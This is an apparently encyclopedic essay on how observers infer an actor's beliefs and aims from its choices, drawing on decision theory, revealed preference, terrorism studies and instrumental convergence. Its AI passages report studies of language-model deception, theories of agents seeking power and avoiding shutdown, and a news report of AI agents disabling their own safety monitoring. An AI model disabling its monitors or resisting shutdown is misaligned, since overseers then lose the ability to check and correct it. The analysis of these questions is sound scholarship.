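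Lewis thought Davidson's approach relied too heavily on language. He preferred to work out a person's beliefs and desires from everything they do, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then to ask what their words mean. This order seems safer for interpreting a militia that makes speeches to journalists.

Richard Grandy proposed a different presumption, the *principle of humanity*, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* summarises it as ascribing to the speaker the attitudes the interpreter supposes he would have in the speaker's circumstances. It can therefore be better to attribute an understandable mistake to the speaker than a true belief he had no way of reaching. If the only radio station in the valley has reported for years that the army burns shrines, an official who follows Grandy will assume the militia believes it, even though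 he knows it is false. Lewis's improved version of charity comes close to Grandy's principle.

### Actors unlike the observer

All these principles presume that the actor resembles the observer, and an observer who presumes too much resemblance is projecting. But without any such presumption, he has to take seriously every pair of numbers whose product is less than 4, including the pair for a militia that loves money but thinks the capital's banknotes are cursed. The stranger the actor, the more the observer needs a presumption to limit the possibilities, and the less reason he has to trust the presumption that the actor resembles him. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence could each interpret the same person charitably and reach three different results.

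One response is to assume less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides Davidson's principle of charity into coherence, the assumption that a person's beliefs largely fit together, and correspondence, the assumption that they are largely true in the interpreter's view. An official who shares none of the militia's religious beliefs can still expect it not to believe both that the capital will pay and that it won't. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that interpreters don't need charity to ascribe beliefs at all. If interpretation were charitable by nature, McGinn argues, sceptical worries about the external world would not even arise, which is absurd. McGinn would have the interpreter start with what the person perceives, then ascribe beliefs and meanings. This requires the interpreter and the person to have similar senses, but not similar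 opinions. It helps more with beliefs than with desires, though, since an official could know everything the militia has seen and still not know how much it cares about the shrine.

The desires an observer attributes to an actor need some limits too. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis, Elliott quotes Lewis's view that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Elliott reads Lewis's principle as presuming the values common to human beings, and thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians different ones. But observers can set the limits too narrowly even for their own species, like the official who can't imagine caring about a shrine.

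Lewis later decided that he had stated his problem too individualistically, and in a postscript in *Philosophical Papers* (Lewis 1983) he proposed interpreting unusual individuals through their kind. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In these machines, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17, because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. It still means this in a defective machine where the state has unusual effects. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that works as a desire for fame in most people, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire.

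This gives the officials little practical help. They can't compare the militia's inner states with those of other groups, and they would have to decide what kind of group it is. If they class it with armed bands that live off a road, the refusal looks like bargaining for a higher price. If they class it with religious guardians, the refusal suggests that the shrine is not for sale. Lewis accepted that it may be unclear which kind to use, and that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that different choices lead to conflicting interpretations. If Karl were unique, the observer would have to interpret him without comparing him to others.

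### What preferences alone can fix

Observers would need fewer assumptions if an actor's choices determined both its beliefs and its desires. Decision theorists have proved *representation theorems* that seem to show they do. These theorems apply to any actor whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, for instance that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Some probability function and some utility function then fit the actor's preferences, meaning that it always prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. In the strongest theorems, only one probability function fits, and only one utility function apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

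A simple bet could separate what the militia's commander wants from what he believes. The official lets him choose between receiving some gold if the capital keeps a certain promise and receiving the same gold if a ball drawn from a bag is red. Since the prize is the same, how much he wants it doesn't affect his choice, and he should pick the event he thinks is more likely. If he is indifferent when three balls in ten are red, he thinks the capital has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its promise. The official can then return to the refused offer. If 0.3 times the value of the money was less than 4, the money was worth less than about 13.

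Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem lets an observer separate what ordinary people want from what they believe using physical facts alone. In their view, each theorem either leaves the actor's beliefs underdetermined, doesn't apply because real people don't meet its conditions, or requires information the observer can't get.

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis and Davidson relied on, an actor's preferences can fit more than one probability function. The actor ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news, so a proposition that is already certain has a utility of 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider a woman called Karla and two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and the other is that it will snow in Copenhagen that month and she will have a successful career. Her preferences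 could fit both a probability function that makes the London proposition likelier and one that makes the Copenhagen proposition likelier. The invented numbers below show how.

| Proposition | Probability, reading A | Utility, reading A | Probability, reading B | Utility, reading B | Probability × utility, both readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London snow and career | 0.40 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.875 | 1.2 |
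| Not both of these | 0.60 | −2 | 0.36 | −3.33 | −1.2 |
| Copenhagen snow and career | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Not both of these | 0.50 | −1 | 0.40 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

Multiplying each probability in reading A by 1 + 0.2 × utility, and dividing each utility by the same factor, gives reading B. The products stay the same, and so does the order of the utilities, which is Karla's order of preference. But she thinks Copenhagen is more likely than London on reading A, and less likely on reading B. The same conversion works for everything she has a view on, provided every utility is above −5. So even someone who knew all her preferences couldn't tell which reading was right. Her preferences would determine her probabilities if her utilities had no upper or lower limit, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unbounded.

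The bet with the bag avoided this problem because the prize was the same on both sides. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory uses that device systematically, but it requires the actor to have preferences among all possible ways of attaching consequences to states of the world. These include *constant acts*, which have the same consequence whatever happens. Many such acts are impossible. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have weakened the requirement to two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even this is too much. Suppose Karla believes that a meteorite might soon kill everyone. She would need a preference about an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. It is doubtful that anyone would have beliefs and desires if having them required such preferences.

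Even an actor who met Savage's conditions might value the same prize differently in different states, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. Suppose the commander bets bundles of the capital's banknotes on whether its government will last the year. He thinks it equally likely to survive or fall, but a bundle is worth 10 to him if the government survives and only 5 if it falls, because the notes will lose half their value. A bundle staked on survival is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and one staked on the fall is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. An observer who assumes that a bundle is worth 7.5 either way will get the same figures by giving survival a probability of two-thirds and the fall one-third. As long as two bundles are worth twice as much as one, the two accounts fit every such bet equally well. The observer will therefore report that the commander thinks the government will probably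 survive, when he thinks the odds are even and expects the notes to lose value if it falls.

Savage gets a unique probability function only by using the same utility scale in every state. The commander's bets can show that he prefers more notes to fewer whatever happens to the government, but not that he values a note equally in each case. Betting in gold might help, but the observer would then have to assume that the commander values gold equally in each case, which is an assumption about his desires.

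Other decision theorists remove the ambiguity by adding information, but an observer may not have access to it. James Joyce supplements Jeffrey's theory with a ranking of how confident the actor is in each proposition. This would settle which of Karla's readings is right, but it is part of what the observer was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that if there is chicken for dinner there will be white wine to learning that if there is beef there will be beer. People plausibly have such preferences, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no way to set up a choice that reveals them. An observer can offer a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but that tests a preference between meals rather than between conditionals.

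### A defence of Lewis

Elliott replies that the trilemma fails against Lewis, who never claimed that preferences alone fix beliefs and desires. The theorems' axioms are sufficient but not necessary for finding a probability and a utility function, so a person could violate some of them and still have perfectly coherent attitudes. Lewis also expected people to be only roughly rational, and he allowed the observer to use the actor's evidence, along with limits on what it is reasonable to expect and to want.

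Elliott emphasizes how the actor would behave if it had different evidence. Someone who fears clowns may never meet one, but part of having the fear is being disposed to run from one. The neighbour's guarantee is a test of this kind because it gives the militia a new reason to expect payment, and the official can see what the militia does next.

Elliott also explains why removing an option can mislead an observer. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. Removing his first choice affects what he does only if he learns that he can't change lanes. He may then suppose that the other cyclist can't either, so he stops instead of continuing. His beliefs have changed, but not his basic desires. Similarly, if the capital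 closes the road to the bridge to see whether the militia will fall back on the shrine, the militia may conclude that an invasion is coming and flee the valley. The officials would then learn little about how it had ranked the bridge and the shrine.

Elliott's reply convincingly explains what Lewis meant, but a practical observer still faces much of the original difficulty. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an observer can't apply charity without knowing how Karla interprets her evidence and what she believed before she got it. On Elliott's account, the observer works these out together, with each part of the interpretation constraining the others. The result then depends on assumptions about which expectations and desires are reasonable, and Elliott acknowledges that Lewis only sketched them. Lewis offered a "credo" rather than a proof that a single solution would remain. If someone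 showed him two perfect solutions that differed in more than grammatical detail, he would conclude that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. His confidence is easier to share when the actor is a neighbour than when it is a militia whose idea of a reasonable desire is in doubt.

### Preferences revealed to those who know the beliefs

Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. He thought its defenders had confused a legitimate concern for testability with a demand to avoid all reference to subjective states. Beck sets out the argument from belief, which he traces to Hausman and Alexander Rosenberg. A choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the actor thinks she is choosing,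 as with Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream. Likewise, an observer can infer her beliefs from her behaviour only if he already knows her preferences.

The problem is easy to miss in simple models of shopping, which assume that consumers know everything relevant about what they buy. It is easier to see in game theory, which Hausman considered an especially vivid case, because a player's best move can depend on what she expects the others to do. A militia that fires first on an army patrol may want a fight, or it may want peace but expect the patrol to fire.

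Defenders of revealed preference can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. On this view, preferring falafel means choosing it in circumstances that include believing it is vegetarian. Francesco Guala rejected this reply because it brings back the psychological concepts that the defenders wanted to eliminate. Johanna Thoma has since proposed a more limited version, in which economists refer to the actor's beliefs about its options but not to its motives. They describe each option by the perceived features that would affect the choice. For example, a woman drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. An economist can record that she prefers tea before an important meeting and coffee otherwise, without saying why.

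Beck objects that the meeting makes a difference to the agent's choice because she cares about its effects, so an economist who includes it in the description is already using information about her motives without calling it that. Thoma's economist could still discover that meetings matter by comparing days with and without them, without starting from a theory of her motives. But he would need to know on which days she believed she had a meeting. The dispute is about what preferences are, and neither side offers a way to infer them while ignoring beliefs.

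### Language models

In everyday life, people can often work out what someone wants because they already have a good idea of what that person believes, or the reverse. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer predict the third. With animals, the observer can usually assume the basic desires and infer beliefs from actions. Neither desires nor beliefs can be safely assumed with a language model, because researchers disagree about what drives models have, if any, and a model's beliefs depend far more on context than an animal's or a person's do.

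One of their examples has the same structure as the militia's refusal. A user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The model gives a wrong letter. It may believe the user's story, want to prevent harm and intend to deceive him. Or it may have read the message as an instruction to answer falsely, and not intend to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemma 3, the model frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. They thought deception unlikely in those cases, since a model trying to deceive the user would not reveal what it was doing, but they warned that other models might interpret the same request differently.

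An observer can't assume that a model holds the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had changed its beliefs about itself. When they gave Gemini more theatrical roles, such as a secret service agent guarding a bunker, it almost always dropped them when told to stop roleplaying. So a model that contradicts something it said elsewhere may be lying, playing a part or reporting a different belief.

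Lewis's appeal to an actor's kind doesn't settle the matter either, because a model could be grouped with its own copies, with language models in general, or with the people whose writing it learned from. Each grouping supports different guesses about what the model wants. An observer also can't compare what a model says with what it does if it only converses. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which take actions, such as coding agents, may be easier to interpret because they have more chances to contradict their statements through their actions.

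## Separating final aims from means and side effects

An observer who knows what an actor believes can still mistake a means or a side effect for a *final aim*, something the actor wants for its own sake. Suppose the militia fights hard for the bridge because it needs the tolls to pay the men who guard the shrine. An official who concludes that its final aim is money has mistaken a means for that aim. If the checkpoint also delays ambulances and some patients die, the official would make a similar mistake by concluding that the militia wants to kill the sick, because the deaths are a side effect.

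The militia would be equally likely to hold the bridge whether its aim was to protect the shrine or to collect tolls, so holding the bridge is not evidence for one aim over the other. Ten years of reports that it holds the bridge should not change the official's probabilities, even though each would fit his theory that the militia is greedy. He would learn more by finding out where the money goes. A militia that collects tolls for the shrine's sake should stop wanting more money once it has paid for the shrine's defence, or at least spend any surplus on the shrine.

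### Means that serve almost any end

Money is useful for so many purposes that an actor's pursuit of it usually reveals little about its final aim. Researchers who study advanced AI use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Steve Omohundro presented an early version of this idea in a 2008 talk on "The Basic AI Drives", which *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) transcribes. A page on his website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot. The robot needs computing resources to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of acquiring computing resources and money.

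In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them because each raises the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations. Even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself.

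Bostrom wanted to predict what a machine would do without knowing its final goal. The same reasoning makes it hard to infer the goal from what the machine does. Someone who watched the pi machine seize power stations could not tell whether its goal was to calculate decimals or make paperclips. They also could not tell from the scale of the seizures how ambitious the goal was. Bostrom points out that a machine built to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources indefinitely, if doing so had no drawback, to check repeatedly that it had made 32. In the valley, rifles, cash and friends in parliament would help the militia to protect the shrine, enrich its leaders or keep the capital out, so the officials can't tell from any of these which of the three aims the militia has.

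### How strong the convergence is

Several philosophers think Bostrom was too quick to infer that an agent would pursue something because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop to amass resources.

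If these critics are right, an observer can still learn something from the pursuit of a convergent means, especially when the actor sacrifices other things for it. A bank robbery shows that the robber cares less about the law and the bank's staff than about whatever he wants the money for, though it doesn't show that he wants money for its own sake. Likewise, if the militia shells a village to keep the bridge, the officials can tell that it puts its aim above the villagers, even though they still can't tell whether that aim is the shrine or the tolls.

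Gallow also tested the thesis formally by imagining an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asking which acts it would be more likely than chance to choose. He found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals.

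Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that agents will seek power. They showed that, across all the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the situations it could reach, the agent does better by keeping more options open in at least as many cases as not. Keeping options open usually means not letting anyone shut it down. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reassigned ones. He also shows that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the situations. If being shut down were modelled as a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could only count sheep in different ways, the same theorem would imply that agents tend to choose it. An observer should therefore be wary of estimating how probable an aim is by counting the possible aims that resemble it.

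Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. Being able to bring about a wider range of outcomes never leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, if it gives up nothing to get the extra options. But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. His proof compares two kinds of power over four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should choose A, which lets it rule that outcome out, whereas B would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting it instead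 of 1/3.

An observer can use this result because, although both agents seek power, the kind each chooses is evidence of its aims. If the militia could have either a veto over troop movements in the valley or a larger share of the provincial budget, and chose the veto, it would seem more likely to fear one particular thing than to want wealth. Tarsney thinks convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. A bid for that kind of power would therefore be especially poor evidence of what the agent meant to do with it.

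### Reading aims from effects

People often take the result of an action to be its purpose. This is the central idea of *correspondent inference theory*, which Edward Jones and Keith Davis set out in 1965. Jones, a social psychologist, gave the example of a boy who sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter and infers that she wanted quiet. The boy may be right, but the room would have become just as quiet if she had closed the door to keep out a draught.

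In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) used the theory to explain why governments so rarely give in to terrorists. He studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and identified 42 policy objectives, such as establishing a Kurdish state or severing relations between Greece and the United States. He counted an objective as achieved if the group had fully or partly attained it, even before 2001, and attributed each success to terrorism, whatever else might have contributed.

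The groups had achieved three of the 42 objectives, or 7 per cent. Hezbollah had driven international peacekeepers and later Israel out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers had won control of parts of Sri Lanka. Abrahms notes that the leading study of economic sanctions, which scholars consider only minimally effective, found a success rate of 34 per cent. Both successful groups attacked military targets more often than civilian ones. In his data, such groups achieved three of their 14 objectives, while groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28.

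Abrahms argues that people in the target country see dead civilians, widespread fear and a damaged economy, and infer that the attackers wanted these things. They conclude that the group means to destroy their society, whatever it demands, and so see no point in making concessions.

Abrahms's main example is the bombing of apartment buildings in Russia in September 1999, which killed 229 people. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, most Russians had thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and by two to one they preferred an independent Chechnya to continuing the war. After the bombings those proportions reversed. Only 15 per cent now believed the Chechens were fighting for independence, and Russians were almost twice as likely to name motives such as killing Russians or bringing Russia to its knees. Yet according to Abrahms, specialists widely agreed that the Chechens'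 aim had stayed the same.

Besides the bombings, Russia had gone back to war between the two sets of polls, and Vladimir Putin had begun to call the Chechens simply "terrorists". But when pollsters asked Russians why they no longer trusted the Chechens to keep a land-for-peace deal, the most common answer was the terrorist acts.

Abrahms found similar reasoning in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Americans became reluctant to fly, and President George W. Bush said that the terrorists "want us to stop flying". But al-Qaida's statements focused on American troops in the Gulf and American support for Israel and certain Muslim rulers, and hardly mentioned aims like the one Bush described.

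There is also evidence from a comparison of individual Israelis' opinions during the first Palestinian uprising, from 1987 to 1991. Only 15 per cent of Palestinian demonstrations were violent, but 80 per cent of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent. Edy Kaufman found that, whatever their political affiliation, Israelis who thought so were more likely to believe that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel. That belief could also affect how violent the methods seemed, since people who already held it may have noticed and remembered more of the violence.

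### Objections to Abrahms

Abrahms can say that the public misread a group's aim only if he knows what the aim was. He treats groups' stated goals as generally reliable because he sees terrorism as a way of communicating demands. If a group secretly wanted to destroy its enemy, a public that inferred this from the damage would be right. Some groups openly stated this aim. Abrahms classed 25 of the 42 objectives as "maximalist", meaning that the group wanted to transform a country's political system or annihilate the country. His theory therefore identifies a mistake only about groups with more limited goals, which is why he chose three case studies where he thought the goals were limited.

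Another weakness of the Russian case is that nobody has definitively established who planted the bombs. Abrahms acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that what matters is whom the Russian public blamed. That is a good reply if the question is how people infer motives. But the case can't show that Russians misjudged the bombers' purpose, because we can't check that purpose without knowing who the bombers were.

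Scholars also dispute how often terrorism works. Robert Pape had earlier counted six successes among eleven suicide-bombing campaigns. Abrahms objects that Pape treated limited tactical gains as victories. For example, Pape counted Israel's partial withdrawals of 1994 as two successes, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 per cent in the same period. Abrahms's own total depends on how he classified four "limited successes", which he counted as neither successes nor failures. Counting them as successes would raise the success rate to 17 per cent, and three of the four belonged to groups that mainly attacked civilians. His contrast between civilian and military targets also rests on the achievements of only two organisations.

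Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, accept that terrorism rarely succeeds but offer a counterexample, the March 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, which killed 191 people. They believe the bombers mainly wanted Spain to withdraw its troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. Three days after the attack, Spanish voters replaced the government with the Socialists, who had promised to leave Iraq and soon did. The public seems to have understood the bombers' aim, since 49 per cent of Spaniards in one poll thought a withdrawal would make further attacks less likely.

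Abrahms replied that polls had shown the parties almost level before the attack, so the Socialists might have won anyway. He also argued that voters punished the government mainly for blaming the Basque group ETA, not for sending troops to Iraq. Dannenbaum (2011) concludes that the bombings did contribute to the Socialist victory, but sees little reason to think other terrorists could repeat the effect. Abrahms took the other half of the objection more seriously, conceding that Madrid helps to show when attacks on civilians might work. People don't always infer that bombers want destruction, and the Spanish may have been less likely to do so because many already opposed the war.

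In Cato Unbound's *Does Terrorism Really Pay Politically?*, Abrahms responds to the sociologist Paddy Hillyard, who had emphasised that terrorism provokes governments to overreact. Abrahms objects that terrorism can't fail if both concessions and overreaction count as success. After 2001 the United States increased its troops in the Gulf fifteenfold, and many observers concluded that Osama bin Laden had wanted to provoke an occupation, although he had demanded that the troops leave. An observer who chooses the aim after seeing the result will always find that the actor got what it wanted, just as someone could always say that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is.

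### Two tests

To find out whether an effect was the purpose of an action, an observer can ask whether the actor would still have acted if the effect had not followed. Suppose a militia's checkpoint delays ambulances and patients die. Officials could open a separate lane for ambulances. If the militia keeps running its checkpoint but leaves the lane open, the deaths were a side effect. If it blocks the lane, they may have been the purpose. When officials can't change anything themselves, they can look for past occasions when the usual effect failed to occur and see whether the actor did anything to restore it.

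This test separates side effects from things the actor wants, but it doesn't separate means from ends, because an actor will also try to restore a means. To tell those apart, the observer can check whether the actor switches when an easier route to its supposed end becomes available. Bostrom's pi machine might cooperate with people for as long as that was the best way to get more decimals of pi. He expects that its behaviour would change at once if destroying people became a better way, which would show that its cooperation had been a means.

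The table applies both tests to the militia's tolls. In one, a new road takes all traffic from the bridge. In the other, a pilgrims' association offers to guard the shrine for free if the militia stops collecting tolls.

| What the tolls are to the militia | Traffic moves to a new road | Pilgrims offer free guards in exchange for an end to tolls |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect of holding the bridge for defence | Stays at the bridge | Accepts |
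| A means of paying the shrine's guards | Moves its toll post to the new road | Accepts |
| The final aim | Moves its toll post to the new road | Refuses |

A test of an actor's aims has to offer it a new means that serves one suspected aim and not the others. To learn whether a militia wants only tolls or only to protect the shrine, the pilgrims have to offer it guards rather than cash. Money serves almost any aim, so either militia would gladly exchange the tolls for a larger payment.

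Both tests depend on what the actor believes. A militia devoted to the shrine will keep its tolls if it doubts that the pilgrims can fight. Similarly, Abrahms suggests that groups may keep attacking civilians, though this rarely gets them what they demand, because they overestimate how well terrorism works or expect peaceful protest to work even less well. Bin Laden often cited the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as proof that terrorism succeeds. But Abrahms also suggests that groups may care as much about intermediate objectives, such as attention and support, which terrorism often achieves. In that case, their refusal to switch tactics would be evidence that the stated goal was not their only aim.

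These tests can be hard to apply even to an actor whose makers can examine it closely. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened their own safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The company could not determine whether the agents were evading oversight or following instructions too zealously, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

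A means can also become an end. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake only later. Abrahms concedes that violence can sustain itself and distort the goals of those who use it, until their means and ends are hard to tell apart. If the men at the bridge have built houses and raised families on the tolls, the militia may turn down the pilgrims' guards even though it first took the bridge to pay for the shrine. The officials would learn from the refusal what the militia wants now, but not why it took the bridge.

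## Testing whether the choices fit any stable objective

Offering the militia free guards reveals its aim only if that aim stays the same between offers. If its factions take turns in command, the militia might accept the guards in June and turn them away in October. Before asking what the objective is, an observer can check whether the militia's choices fit any stable objective by looking for choices that contradict each other.

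Economists developed this check to test shoppers' choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Paul Samuelson proposed a rule for pairs of purchases in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved what such a rule implies about the shopper, and in 1982 Hal Varian set out the testing procedures that economists still use.

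### Choices that contradict each other

An option is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the actor chose it when the other was also within its budget. Suppose the militia has 10 wagonloads of supplies a month for its guards. The officials count guard-days in hundreds and write each month's deployment as (bridge, shrine). In the first month, snow makes the shrine hard to reach, so a hundred guard-days take 1 wagonload at the bridge and 2 at the shrine. The militia deploys (2, 4), which uses 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 wagonloads. In the second month, floods around the bridge reverse the two amounts, and the militia deploys (4, 2), which also uses 10.

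In the first month, the militia chose (2, 4) even though (4, 2) would have used only 8 units of supplies and left some for more guards, so it must have preferred (2, 4). In the second month, it chose (4, 2) even though (2, 4) would have used only 8 units, so by the same reasoning it must have preferred (4, 2). No fixed ranking can produce both choices if the militia always prefers more guards to fewer.

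The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, extends this to records of any length. If an actor chose A when it could have had B, and chose B when it could have had C, then A is revealed preferred to C, even if the actor never had to choose between them. GARP then requires that the actor never chose C when A would have cost less. Following Hausman's point about belief, the prices must be the ones the militia believed it faced.

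Suppose instead that the militia had deployed (4, 3) in the first month and (2, 6) in the second. Each would again have cost 10, but this time the militia could not have afforded either one in the month it chose the other.

| Deployment (bridge, shrine) | Cost in the first month | Cost in the second month |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 4), chosen in the first month of record A | 10 | 8 |
| (4, 2), chosen in the second month of record A | 8 | 10 |
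| (4, 3), chosen in the first month of record B | 10 | 11 |
| (2, 6), chosen in the second month of record B | 14 | 10 |

Record A violates GARP and record B satisfies it. But the officials can't tell from record B which of the two deployments in it the militia prefers, since the militia never turned one down for the other.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, one that rises as the actor gets more, would have led it to make all of them. This is also equivalent to a set of inequalities that a computer can check. The observer looks for a score u for each month's deployment and a positive number λ for each month, which is roughly the value of one more wagonload in that month. For every pair of months s and t, they must satisfy

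u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of deployment s in month t − cost of deployment t in month t).

In record A, the militia each time chose a deployment that cost 2 more than the other one. The inequalities are therefore u(2) ≤ u(1) − 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 2λ(2). They have no solution, because each score would have to be lower than the other. In record B, the inequalities are u(2) ≤ u(1) + 4λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) + λ(2), which have many solutions. If both λs are 1, the second deployment's score can be anything from 1 below the first's to 4 above it.

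The theorem therefore doesn't give the observer a unique utility function. One function that fits record B ranks the first deployment higher, another ranks the second higher, and a third ranks them equal. Any function that fits can also be stretched or squeezed without changing the order of the options. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, adds that if any such function fits a finite record, so does one that is continuous and concave, meaning roughly that each extra guard adds no more value than the one before. So an observer can't discover from purchases like these that the actor's real utility function has jumps.

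The full set of fitting functions can still be useful for prediction. Suppose that in a third month a hundred guard-days cost 1 wagonload at either site, and the militia has 8 wagonloads. It could put any number of its 800 guard-days at the bridge, but if it deploys in whole hundreds, it must put between 200 and 500 there to stay consistent with record B. Observing more choices would narrow the range further. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, the preferences that fit a growing series of pairwise choices converge on the actor's true preferences. The main condition is that the actor is never indifferent across a whole region of options. The result holds even if the actor makes mistakes, as long as it picks its preferred option more than half the time.

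Even with a complete ranking of deployments, the officials could not tell whether the militia fights for the shrine or the tolls, because guards are a means to both.

### How serious a contradiction is

A single slip can make a record of a thousand choices fail GARP, so economists also measure how badly it fails. *Afriat's efficiency index* shrinks the actor's budgets until the contradictions disappear. In record A, the deployment that the militia turned down would have used 8 of its 10 wagonloads each month. If the officials treat the militia as having had only 8 wagonloads, that deployment would have used the whole budget, and choosing something else no longer proves a strict preference. The index for record A is therefore 0.8. A record with no contradictions scores 1.

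Inconsistency can also be measured by the harm it can do. A contractor who bought each of record A's deployments in the month when it cost 8 wagonloads, and sold it in the month when the militia was willing to pay 10, would make a profit of 4 wagonloads on sales of 20. Economists call an actor that others can exploit like this a *money pump*. A third measure is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other, which in record A is one month out of two.

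Afriat's index is easy to interpret but can mislead. One large contradiction can give a lower score than many small ones. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also points out that the index can equal 1 for a record that fails GARP, if an option the actor turned down would have cost exactly the actor's whole budget. There is also no natural cutoff for calling an actor consistent enough. Varian suggested 0.95, which many researchers have used for want of a better figure.

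### Whether a random chooser would have passed

A pass is informative only if an actor without a stable objective would probably have failed. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring this *power* with imaginary actors who choose at random among the options that use their whole budget. On the militia's two budgets, a random chooser fails only if it puts fewer than 333 guard-days at the bridge in the first month and fewer than 333 at the shrine in the second. If every point on each budget line is equally likely, each of these has a probability of one in three, so only one random chooser in nine fails.

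The officials should therefore learn very little from record B. If they had thought a stable objective and random deployment equally likely, the militia's pass should raise the probability of a stable objective from 50 to 53 per cent. They would have learned nothing if prices had stayed the same and only the militia's supplies had grown. Whatever it chose with the larger budget would have been out of reach with the smaller one, so no pair of choices could have conflicted. An inconsistent actor can fail the test only if prices change enough for the budgets to cross, and it is more likely to fail when many choices are observed.

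In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) used a far more powerful test. They gave 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel 25 budgets each. In each round, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that varied by round. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round, and the participant was paid one euro for every four points earned in it.

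The participants' average efficiency index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues report in an appendix that 25,000 simulated random choosers averaged 0.659, and that every one of them violated GARP. Most participants were much more consistent than the random choosers, but only 269 participants, or 22.8 per cent, had no violations and so fitted a single utility function exactly. A larger share, 45.2 per cent, scored above Varian's threshold of 0.95.

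People who were younger, richer or better educated had higher consistency scores on average. The gap between the young and the old was the largest, at about five percentage points. Households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, although a correlation can't show that consistency caused the greater wealth.

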